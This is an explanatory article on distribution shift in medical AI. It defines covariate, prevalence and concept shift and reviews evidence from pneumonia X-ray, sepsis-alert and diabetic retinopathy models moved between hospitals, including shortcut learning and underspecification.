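# Distribution shift and the limits of AI trustworthiness: what robustness can and cannot guarantee in new hospitals and other new settings

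## What a test score shows, and what distribution shift is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It is a common reason for a medical model to score well in development and then do badly in a clinic. Statisticians have worked on versions of the problem since at least the 1970s, under several names, including dataset shift and data drift. More recently, philosophers have taken an interest because the problem raises an old question in the theory of knowledge about when a method's past success entitles anyone to rely on it somewhere new. In that debate, robustness is, roughly, the stability of a model's performance when conditions change, and trustworthiness concerns whether users may rely on the model.

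Suppose Hospital A builds a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The model scores well in Hospital A's tests, and Hospital B buys it. Hospital B has different patients, scanners and record-keeping practices, and nobody has a full list of the differences. What can Hospital B infer from Hospital A's test score?

### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

The model is a classifier, a function f that takes an input X (the pixels of the X-ray) and returns one label from a fixed list. The true label Y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. A training algorithm finds f by searching a large family of candidate functions for one whose outputs match the labels that people have already given to old X-rays.

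Testing the chosen function on the same cases would overstate its accuracy, since the algorithm chose it for fitting them. A rich enough family of functions includes some that fit pure noise. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, note that a deep neural network (the type of model behind most image classifiers) will fit white noise closely in training and then fail on the next sample. Developers guard against this problem, called overfitting, by splitting the data at random. Usually, the algorithm fits candidate models to a training set, and the developers choose between settings with a validation set and keep a test set aside until the end (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023, *Beyond generalization*). The test set is good for only one use, because anyone who looks at the score, adjusts the model and tests again has begun to fit the test set as well. Castro, Walker and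 Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this leak a major problem for regulators.

Suppose Hospital A tests its model on N held-out cases drawn at random from a probability distribution P. The model's accuracy is the probability that its prediction f(X) equals the correct answer Y for a random case from P, and its success rate on the test cases is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the probability that the test score differs from the true accuracy by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). For 1,000 test cases and a difference of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. As Grote and colleagues point out, the guarantee applies to the procedure before anyone draws the sample. The cases actually drawn may still be unrepresentative, though this is rare when N is large.

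The bound requires the cases to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that one case carries no information about another. Four mammograms from one woman's examination are not independent, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, sampled whole examinations rather than single images in their mammography experiments. "Identically distributed" means that every case comes from the same distribution P, which specifies how often each combination of image and diagnosis occurs.

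The second requirement is the problem for Hospital B. Let P be the training distribution, from which Hospital A's training and test cases both came, and let Q be the deployment distribution, from which Hospital B's patients come. The derivation of the bound uses only P, so doubling the test set just narrows the margin around the model's estimated success rate at Hospital A. Random splitting doesn't help either, because a random portion of Hospital A's X-rays has the same peculiarities as the rest. Hospital B can't simply monitor the model's success rate after installing it because, as Castro and colleagues observe, cases in clinical use arrive without true labels. Unless Hospital B collects its own labels, it has to assume something about how Q relates to P.

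### Three kinds of shift

The natural things to assume come from taking the distribution apart. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is the frequency of each kind of image, and P(Y|X) is the probability of pneumonia given an image. P(Y) is the prevalence of pneumonia, and P(X|Y) is the frequency of each kind of image among people with pneumonia and among people without it. Distribution shift is any difference between P(X, Y) and Q(X, Y). The named kinds of shift are special cases, and in two of them one factor stays fixed while another changes.

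Covariate shift means that the inputs change in frequency while their relation to the labels stays put:

Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X)

Suppose Hospital B serves a retirement town. It sees more scarred lungs and enlarged hearts, but any given X-ray is just as likely to mean pneumonia as it would be at Hospital A. Covariate shift requires only that this likelihood be the same at both hospitals, so the overall rate of pneumonia may well differ if suspicious-looking images are more frequent at one of them. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as its common sources.

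Prevalence shift, also called label shift, runs the other way:

Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), while Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but more patients have it in January.

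Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the same input:

Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X)

If Hospital B's radiologists use a stricter standard for pneumonia, the same X-ray can be labeled 1 at Hospital A and 0 at Hospital B.

These definitions overlap. By Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) depends on the prevalence, so a prevalence shift ordinarily changes it too. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times but much stronger evidence in an epidemic, even if the disease causes coughs exactly as often as before. Most prevalence shifts are therefore also concept shifts under the wide definition above. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) avoids this overlap by also requiring Q(X) = P(X), so that in a strict concept shift the distribution of inputs stays the same. The wide definition is useful for covering every case in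 which an input has come to mean something different, and the strict one for isolating the cases in which nothing else has changed.

Shifts can also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies combined shifts that multiply the probability of each image-label pair by two factors, one that depends only on the image and one that depends only on the label. Any sequence of covariate and prevalence shifts has this form.

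Which factorisation is more natural depends on what causes what. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have come out differently if someone had first edited the image on a computer. A radiologist's outline of a tumour on the scan would change, but a biopsy result would not, because the disease causes both the result and the look of the lesion. Where the disease causes the image, prevalence and appearance are separate mechanisms, so one could plausibly change while the other stays fixed. Where the image causes the label, the same reasoning favours covariate shift.

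### What prevalence does to a positive result

Even the mildest of these shifts can change how likely a given verdict is to be correct. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of those who don't). Under prevalence shift, both figures are the same at Hospital B as at Hospital A. Lipton and colleagues prove this in a lemma. The model's output depends on the disease only through the image, and the mix of images for each label stays the same, so the rate of each output for each label does too. Now suppose the prevalence is 20% at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B, and consider 1,000 patients at each.

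| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A (20% prevalence) | Hospital B (2% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positives | 180 | 18 |
| False positives | 80 | 98 |
| All positives | 260 | 116 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 69% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The accuracy hasn't moved, and yet about five out of six positive results at Hospital B are false alarms. A doctor who treats on a positive result would be right most of the time at Hospital A and wrong most of the time at Hospital B. (Negative results improve slightly, from 97% correct to nearly 100%.)

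Accuracy stays constant here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. In general, accuracy equals sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence). With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, accuracy would rise from 92% to almost 95% after the move to Hospital B, even though positive results would become less reliable. A rule that labels every patient healthy would be 98% accurate there.

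Still, prevalence shift is fairly easy to correct, because Hospital B can calculate its own prevalence without any labels. The model flags 11.6% of its patients, and solving 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.116 for the prevalence π gives 2%. Lipton and colleagues generalise this calculation to any number of labels and prove that the estimate converges on the true prevalence as the data grow. Their proof requires that the training data contain every label that occurs at the new site, that the model's outputs distinguish the labels to some degree, and that the shift is in fact a prevalence shift.

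### What causes shift in a hospital

The formulas are little help in deciding what to look out for on a ward. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists fourteen causes of dataset shift in three groups.

| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Devices that acquire the data | A more sensitive troponin test changes what a detectable level means |
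| | Conventions for storing data | Hospitals move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes |
| | Software | A routine update to the record system redefines a variable |
| Population and setting | Demographics | An urban hospital acquires rural practices |
| | Practice setting | A model from an academic centre goes into community use |
| | Treatments | Statins upset the calibration of cardiovascular risk models |
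| | Incidence of disease | Hospitals differ in their rates and types of pneumonia |
| | Season | Influenza peaks in winter |
| | New diseases and other surprises | Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu epidemic |
| Behaviour | Incentives for clinicians | Payment rules raise the number of recorded sepsis diagnoses |
| | Behaviour of patients | A celebrity's diagnosis brings in people with few or no symptoms |
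| | Clinical practice | Surgical skin markings affect models that classify skin lesions |
| | Nomenclature | The DSM-5 manual redefines autism |
| | The AI system itself | Radiologists lean too heavily on a mammography aid |

Finlayson and colleagues define dataset shift as underperformance caused by a mismatch in the data, so every shift is harmful by their definition. In their main example, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a sepsis alarm in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model had begun to raise spurious alerts. But a change in the data can also leave performance the same or improve it, so it is clearer to define shift separately from its effects. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* does this by counting any difference in the joint distribution, between sites or over time, as a shift.

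Some entries would be easy to miss. Finlayson and colleagues, in the supplement to their letter, cite an analysis of hospital laboratory tests in which a predictive model relied more on when a test was ordered than on its result for up to 86% of the tests. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to a different hour, such a model's inputs would change even though the patients had not.

The last entry in the table is the only one in which the model causes the shift. Freiesleben and Grote use the term performative prediction, from work by Perdomo and colleagues (2020), for predictions that change people's behaviour and thereby the data. They imagine a hospital that uses a COVID-19 model to decide who gets treatment first. Patients who distrust algorithms, or who expect a bad score, may go elsewhere, and the model then operates on a different population from the one it was trained on. In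 symbols, Q depends on f. Hospital B could study its patients carefully before installation and still measure the wrong distribution, because the right one doesn't exist until the model is running. Retraining on the new data produces a new f, which may lead to another new Q. The cycle stops if it reaches an equilibrium, but Freiesleben and Grote note that equilibria exist only under very demanding conditions.

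In *Shift Happens*, Halamka and Cerrato recount a well-known study in which a machine-learning tool rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because asthmatics often got faster and more intensive treatment. If doctors had acted on the prediction and kept asthmatics out of hospital, they would have removed the treatment that made it true. The probability of death given asthma would then have risen, which is a concept shift caused by using the model.

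### Hard cases

Real changes seldom arrive with a label such as "covariate shift" attached, and three ordinary ones put some strain on the definitions.

A new variant of a virus can change the symptoms it causes. In 2020 a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19, but by the end of 2022 they were less common among the infected. Castro and colleagues call this kind of change manifestation shift, and they hold that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about how the manifestations differ. Freiesleben and Grote present the COVID-19 case as label shift, but it doesn't fit Lipton and colleagues' definition, which requires P(X|Y), here the frequency of symptoms among the infected, to stay the same. In the scheme above it is a concept shift in the wide sense, because the same cough now supports a different probability of infection. It may not be one in the strict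 sense, since the frequency of coughs among patients has probably changed too. The calculation that recovered the 2% prevalence at Hospital B would go wrong here because it relies on the old sensitivity.

The shift caused by replacing a scanner mid-year is harder to classify. It can change P(Y|X), because X is the image's pixels. If a certain graininess went with early pneumonia on the old machine but is only noise on the new one, the probability of pneumonia given the same image has changed. By Halamka and Cerrato's account, noise was the problem when a vendor's stroke detector found one of ten known stroke patients in Mayo Clinic's low-dose CT scans. Roschewitz and colleagues, like most of the literature, count a change of scanner as covariate shift, which is intuitive because the patients' lungs are the same as before. Castro and colleagues treat it as a separate kind, acquisition shift,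 in which the anatomy stays fixed and the step from anatomy to image changes.

The new scanner might also produce images that the old one never produced. P(Y|X) has no old value for those images, so whether it has changed is undefined. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definition of concept shift fails wherever the two settings share no inputs, and proposes comparing pairs of inputs, one from each setting. This makes concept shift well defined, but it doesn't supply the missing labels.

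The test score also depends on when the scanner was replaced. If Hospital A splits the whole year's images at random, both the training set and the test set include images from both scanners, and the score is an average across the two. Suppose the model is right 94% of the time on the old machine and 80% on the new one, with equal numbers of scans. The test score is 87%, but accuracy next year will be 80%, because using only the new machine is a distribution shift, even within the same hospital.

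A change in coding rules can cause different kinds of shift depending on whether a model predicts the codes or uses them as inputs. After the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, according to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite. The reported mortality of these patients fell at the same time. If there had simply been more sepsis of the same sort, mortality should have held steady, so hospitals had probably begun to give the code to milder cases. On that reading, a model that predicts recorded sepsis would face a concept shift, although the counts alone would suggest a prevalence shift. For a model that uses codes as inputs, a new code changes the input data, much as a new scanner does. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*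 reports that models trained on diagnosis codes from before the pandemic did worse from 2020 onwards because the frequencies of the codes and the relations between them had changed.

### Why unlabelled data often cannot reveal the kind of shift

Hospital B has plenty of X-rays but, at first, no confirmed diagnoses. It could try to work out which kind of shift it faces by comparing its X-rays with Hospital A's, and then correct for that shift. The figures from the worked example show the problem with this approach.

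Suppose the model predicts pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a white patch, which appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At Hospital A, where prevalence is 20%, 26% of X-rays have a patch. At Hospital B, only 11.6% do. If this is a prevalence shift, 2% of Hospital B's patients have pneumonia, the model is 90% accurate, and 16% of its positive results are correct, as before. If it is a covariate shift, patients with a patch have pneumonia 69% of the time and those without one 2.7% of the time, just as at Hospital A. Prevalence at Hospital B is then about 10%, and accuracy about 94%. Both explanations are consistent with all of Hospital B's X-rays, but a positive result is more than four times as likely to be correct under the covariate shift.

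This is harder to arrange with real images than with a single yes-or-no feature, but the difficulty remains with richer inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, construct a case with a continuous input, in which each label has its own bell curve and only the proportions of the two curves change between settings. The new inputs are again compatible with both covariate shift and prevalence shift. These two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, so any method that estimates the error correctly under one gets it wrong under the other.

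Strict concept shift is worse still, because comparing X-rays cannot detect it, no matter how many are compared. If Hospital B's radiologists use a different standard and nothing else differs, the X-rays at the two hospitals have identical distributions.

Roschewitz and colleagues' method identifies the type of shift in medical images without any labels from the new site. It first tests whether the distribution of the images or of the model's outputs has changed. If so, it estimates the new prevalence and resamples the old data to match. If the old and new images then no longer differ, it classifies the change as prevalence shift. If they still differ, it identifies covariate shift and checks the model's outputs to determine whether prevalence has changed as well. On X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 95% of the time with 1,000 test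 images, changes of scanner or source 89% of the time with about 500, and mixtures 85% of the time with 1,000.

These results don't conflict with Garg and colleagues. The method chooses between prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two, and the experimenters created every shift by resampling, so the right answer was always among the options. Concept shift isn't one of them. In Garg and colleagues' example, where the new inputs look exactly like the old ones mixed in new proportions, the method should answer "prevalence shift" whichever account is true. That is probably a sensible guess, because a change in, say, patients' ages would rarely look so exactly like a change in prevalence. But the guess can be wrong, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction meant for prevalence shift may drastically degrade a model's calibration when the real cause is covariate shift.

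Information from outside the images can decide the matter. A modest number of confirmed diagnoses from Hospital B would help. So would knowing which scanners the hospital bought and when, who assigned the labels and by what rule, and how patients came to be there. Castro and colleagues' first recommendation is to collect such facts before any modelling starts.

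## What happened when medical models moved between hospitals

How much performance a model loses at a new hospital depends on which features it learned to use. Two chest X-ray models can earn the same test score at one hospital by using different parts of the image, and the difference may not matter until the images change. Researchers distinguish two mechanisms, shortcut learning and underspecification. They have also tested many models on data from hospitals not included in training, with results ranging from no loss of performance to predictions no better than chance.

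### Shortcuts and underspecification

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that tracks the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose Hospital A X-rays its sickest patients in bed, and the technicians who do this leave a small metal token in the corner of the image. The token appears on 95% of X-rays with pneumonia and 5% of those without. The white patch from the earlier example appears on 90% and 10%. A model that could use only one feature would be 95% accurate with the token and 90% accurate with the patch, so training favours the token. If Hospital B puts tokens on half of its X-rays regardless of disease, a model that uses the token will be right half the time there, while one that uses the patch would still be right 90% of the time.

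Hospital A's test can't catch this mistake because the token is useful for prediction on Hospital A's data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such cases structural failures. One of its examples is a network that classified skin lesions partly by the surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the best possible model for those photographs would use the ink. But a model meant to help doctors reach that judgement will have to classify lesions that nobody has marked yet.

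A different problem is underspecification, which occurs when a training process could return many models that have equally good test scores but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that at Hospital A the token appears on exactly those X-rays that show a white patch. The two rules then classify every X-ray there the same way, so no amount of data from Hospital A can distinguish them. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the model's starting point), determines which rule the model learns. At Hospital B, one rule is 90% accurate and the other 50%. The developers could have had the better model without losing any test accuracy, but they could not identify it from its test score.

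The mechanisms overlap, since the unlucky model in the second case has also learned a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues separate them by retraining the model. Two identically trained models should show the same defects in use if the only problem is structural, but should differ if the process is underspecified. The researchers trained models repeatedly, changing only things like the seed that didn't affect the ordinary test score, and then ran stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. They did this for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and found evidence of underspecification in all four. A validation study therefore covers only the particular trained model it examined and, strictly speaking, not one that the vendor later retrains on the same data with a new seed.

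### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reported what was, to their knowledge, the first test of whether neural networks for X-rays work on images from outside hospitals. They reproduced a well-known pneumonia detector and trained it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital, or both. They used X-rays from a third source, a network of hospitals in Indiana, only for testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 X-rays.

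The study reports its results as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like sensitivity and specificity, the AUC stays the same under a pure prevalence shift, so a fall in AUC points to some other change or to chance.

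| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a model's performance on data from where it was trained and its performance at an outside hospital. In three of them, the model did significantly worse at the outside hospital. AUC fell by about 0.06 when the NIH model was tested at Mount Sinai, by about 0.09 when the Mount Sinai model was tested at NIH, and by about 0.12 when the model trained on both was tested in Indiana. Scores were also lower in the other two comparisons, both in Indiana, but chance could explain the differences. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these comparisons could easily have missed a real loss.

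The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined patients, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's, about the same as the single-hospital models scored on their own hospitals' patients. Its advantage appears only when it ranks patients from one hospital against patients from the other. Pneumonia was present on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so a model can score well on the combined set by identifying which hospital each image came from. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia prevalence, without using the images, scored 0.861.

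A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture were a strong clue, as in the invented example above, but the network didn't need them. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49, on average, were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

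Zech and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the pneumonia models were recognising the hospital, since showing that a network can do this doesn't prove that they did. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. Pooled scores rose as the hospital became a better predictor of the disease, while scores in Indiana fell below that of the balanced model.

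This is good evidence for a shortcut, but the shortcut doesn't explain every loss in the table. The single-hospital models also did worse at other hospitals, and their training data included no second hospital to distinguish from the first. The labels may be part of the reason. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a report as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used, so some of the shift was probably concept shift. The patients also differed. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes.

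The model whose score dropped most still had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756, though the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The size of a drop measures how far the original test score overstated performance at the new site. A hospital choosing between models should care about how well each one performs there, which the drop doesn't measure.

Building a model for a single hospital wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays of ward patients from X-rays taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the system stored one type of image with its colours inverted.

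Early in the Covid pandemic, developers had few images of the new disease and took them from wherever they could. In the worst case, all the Covid X-rays come from one source and all the others from elsewhere, so a model can tell them apart by recognising the source instead of the disease. The Allen School (2021), a computer science school, reports that Joseph Janizek, a doctoral student there who investigated the problem, calls this worst-case confounding. He and his colleagues built a model representative of dozens of published ones, then adjusted it slightly to reflect the variation that randomness in training might produce. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use* reports that they audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays and saw performance drop on new datasets.

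DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also point out that a shortcut may not impair a model's performance at a new hospital, so testing at a second hospital may not reveal it. If both hospitals put the same kind of token on the X-rays of their sickest patients, a model that relies on these tokens will pass at both.

Zech and colleagues discuss the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH data show the tube. A model that has learned to find tubes might score well at any hospital where doctors treat patients before X-raying them again, but it would miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department, the ones it was supposed to find. So testing a model on a second hospital's data isn't enough unless those data resemble the intended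 use.

### How much one new hospital can establish

Even a test on the right kind of patient at a new hospital may be a poor guide to how a model will perform at the next one. The Camelyon17 data, which many researchers use to study transfer between hospitals, illustrate this. The model must decide whether a small square of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 squares from 30 slides at three hospitals, a test set of 33,560 more squares from the same slides, and a second test set of 85,054 squares from ten slides at a different hospital. Half the squares in each set contain tumour, so prevalence can't explain any difference between the two test scores.

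The 85,054 squares aren't independent, because thousands of them come from the same slide, with the same stain and the same scanner. If they were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give the model's accuracy at the new hospital to within about half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. Even then, all the squares would come from one hospital, so the sample size for a question about new hospitals in general would be one.

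The test hospital in this version of Camelyon17 is also unusual. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version, reports that its designers picked the hospital because its images looked most distinct from the rest. They also held out another hospital for validation, and the results for the two differed enough that they warn that the choice of hospital can significantly affect performance. Picking the most distinct hospital makes sense for a stress test, since an easy case would reveal little, but the resulting loss in performance is not an estimate of the loss to expect at a typical hospital.

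### Sepsis models in American hospitals

The researchers in these studies simulated clinical use. The best-known evidence from a model that hospitals had already installed concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a sepsis model that scores every patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score is high. The model used the same fixed statistical formula at every hospital. Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

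Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about seven out of eight alerts were false alarms. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

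The hospital, the years, the patients and the definition of sepsis all differed between the two evaluations. One of the study's authors said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition that they considered clinically meaningful. The gap between the two AUCs therefore mixes the effect of moving the model with the effect of scoring it against a different definition. The result is equally bad for a doctor in Michigan either way, but the distinction matters to someone who wants to know how well models transfer.

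*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model ranked patients slightly worse than chance at the lowest value and was useful at the highest.

A more recent study shows how much the definition of sepsis alone can affect a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They first trained it on about 250,000 of the system's own encounters from the previous year, and they hid its scores from doctors during the test. They then evaluated the same scores for the same patients against three standard definitions of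 sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition most common in research, 0.94 under the one Medicare uses for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance.

The spread between health systems is about the same. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each. They set each site's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

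| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of positives that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model's positive results are more reliable at MetroHealth than in Michigan, even though MetroHealth has less than half of Michigan's rate of sepsis, which alone would make them less reliable. This is because the model is better at ruling out sepsis in MetroHealth patients who don't have it. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while fewer than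 half did in Michigan and Oregon.

The mix of patients may account for some of this. The AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham covers all encounters, and 68% of those were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis, and it is easy to give them low scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Pooling the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai raised a score in the same way. A hospital with many short visits will tend to report a higher AUC than one with few, even if the model is no better at identifying sepsis among the patients who stay. This probably also helped MetroHealth and Emory, the two sites with the best scores, where the median visit lasted about five hours, compared with about a day in Michigan and Oregon.

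On the same patients, the first version of the model scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version did better at every site, with a narrower gap between the best and worst sites. Each of the four systems had tuned the new model on its own records before switching it on, so these results, though encouraging, don't show that an unchanged model can now move between hospitals without performing worse. Wong and colleagues note that they can't assess the model without this tuning. Even after tuning, the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

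Two other features of the study probably make the model look more accurate than it is. Following Epic's advice, the study excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The definition of sepsis also depends on doctors having ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do so, which could have made the model's predictions more likely to count as correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change when the new model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the older model.

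### Whether fairness moves with the model

Hospitals often check that a model works about equally well for different groups, such as men and women or Black and white patients. This check still uses test data from the training distribution, so both mechanisms of failure apply to it. If women at Hospital A are as likely as men to have a token on their X-rays, a model that relies on tokens may be equally accurate for both there but far less accurate for one at a hospital where the women's ward uses a different scanner. D'Amour and colleagues report that underspecification affects fairness as well as accuracy, so two training runs with the same overall score can produce models that differ in how well they work for particular groups.

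The recent sepsis studies are reassuring about the sites they cover. At the four health systems, Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, under the research definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients, who had sepsis in 2.1% of encounters, and 0.88 for white patients, who had it in 3.3%. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that performance across groups varied with the incidence of sepsis.

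If that pattern is general, a model's equal performance across groups at one hospital depends partly on who the patients are. Suppose two groups at Hospital A have the same rate of sepsis and similar illnesses, and the model ranks patients equally well in both. At Hospital B, one group might consist largely of people with complicated conditions whom smaller hospitals have referred. The model would probably do worse for that group, even though it was unchanged and had passed an honest audit.

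### Models that kept or improved their accuracy

Studies often find that models perform worse in new hospitals, but a model can also do well in settings that look unpromising. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, is a useful case because researchers studied both its accuracy and what happened when clinics in Thailand used it.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The system rejected retinal photographs that fell below a quality threshold, and clinics with poor lighting and long queues produced many of these. MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, and that clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections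 caused further delays. At one clinic, staff could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

Accuracy figures might not reflect any of this. A model that rejects the hard images can remain just as accurate on the rest but be much less useful. The researchers fixed part of the problem. Beede writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that they changed the protocol so that eye specialists would review the rejected images with the patient's records before referring anyone.

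*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the deep learning system was 94.7% accurate, against 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked each image, a difference that chance could explain. The system caught 91.4% of cases, against 84.8% for the specialists. The study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph, and it compared the system with local specialists rather than with the system's own earlier test scores, so it doesn't rule out a drop in accuracy after the move. But it does establish that the system did at least as well as the available experts, which is arguably what a clinic needs to know.

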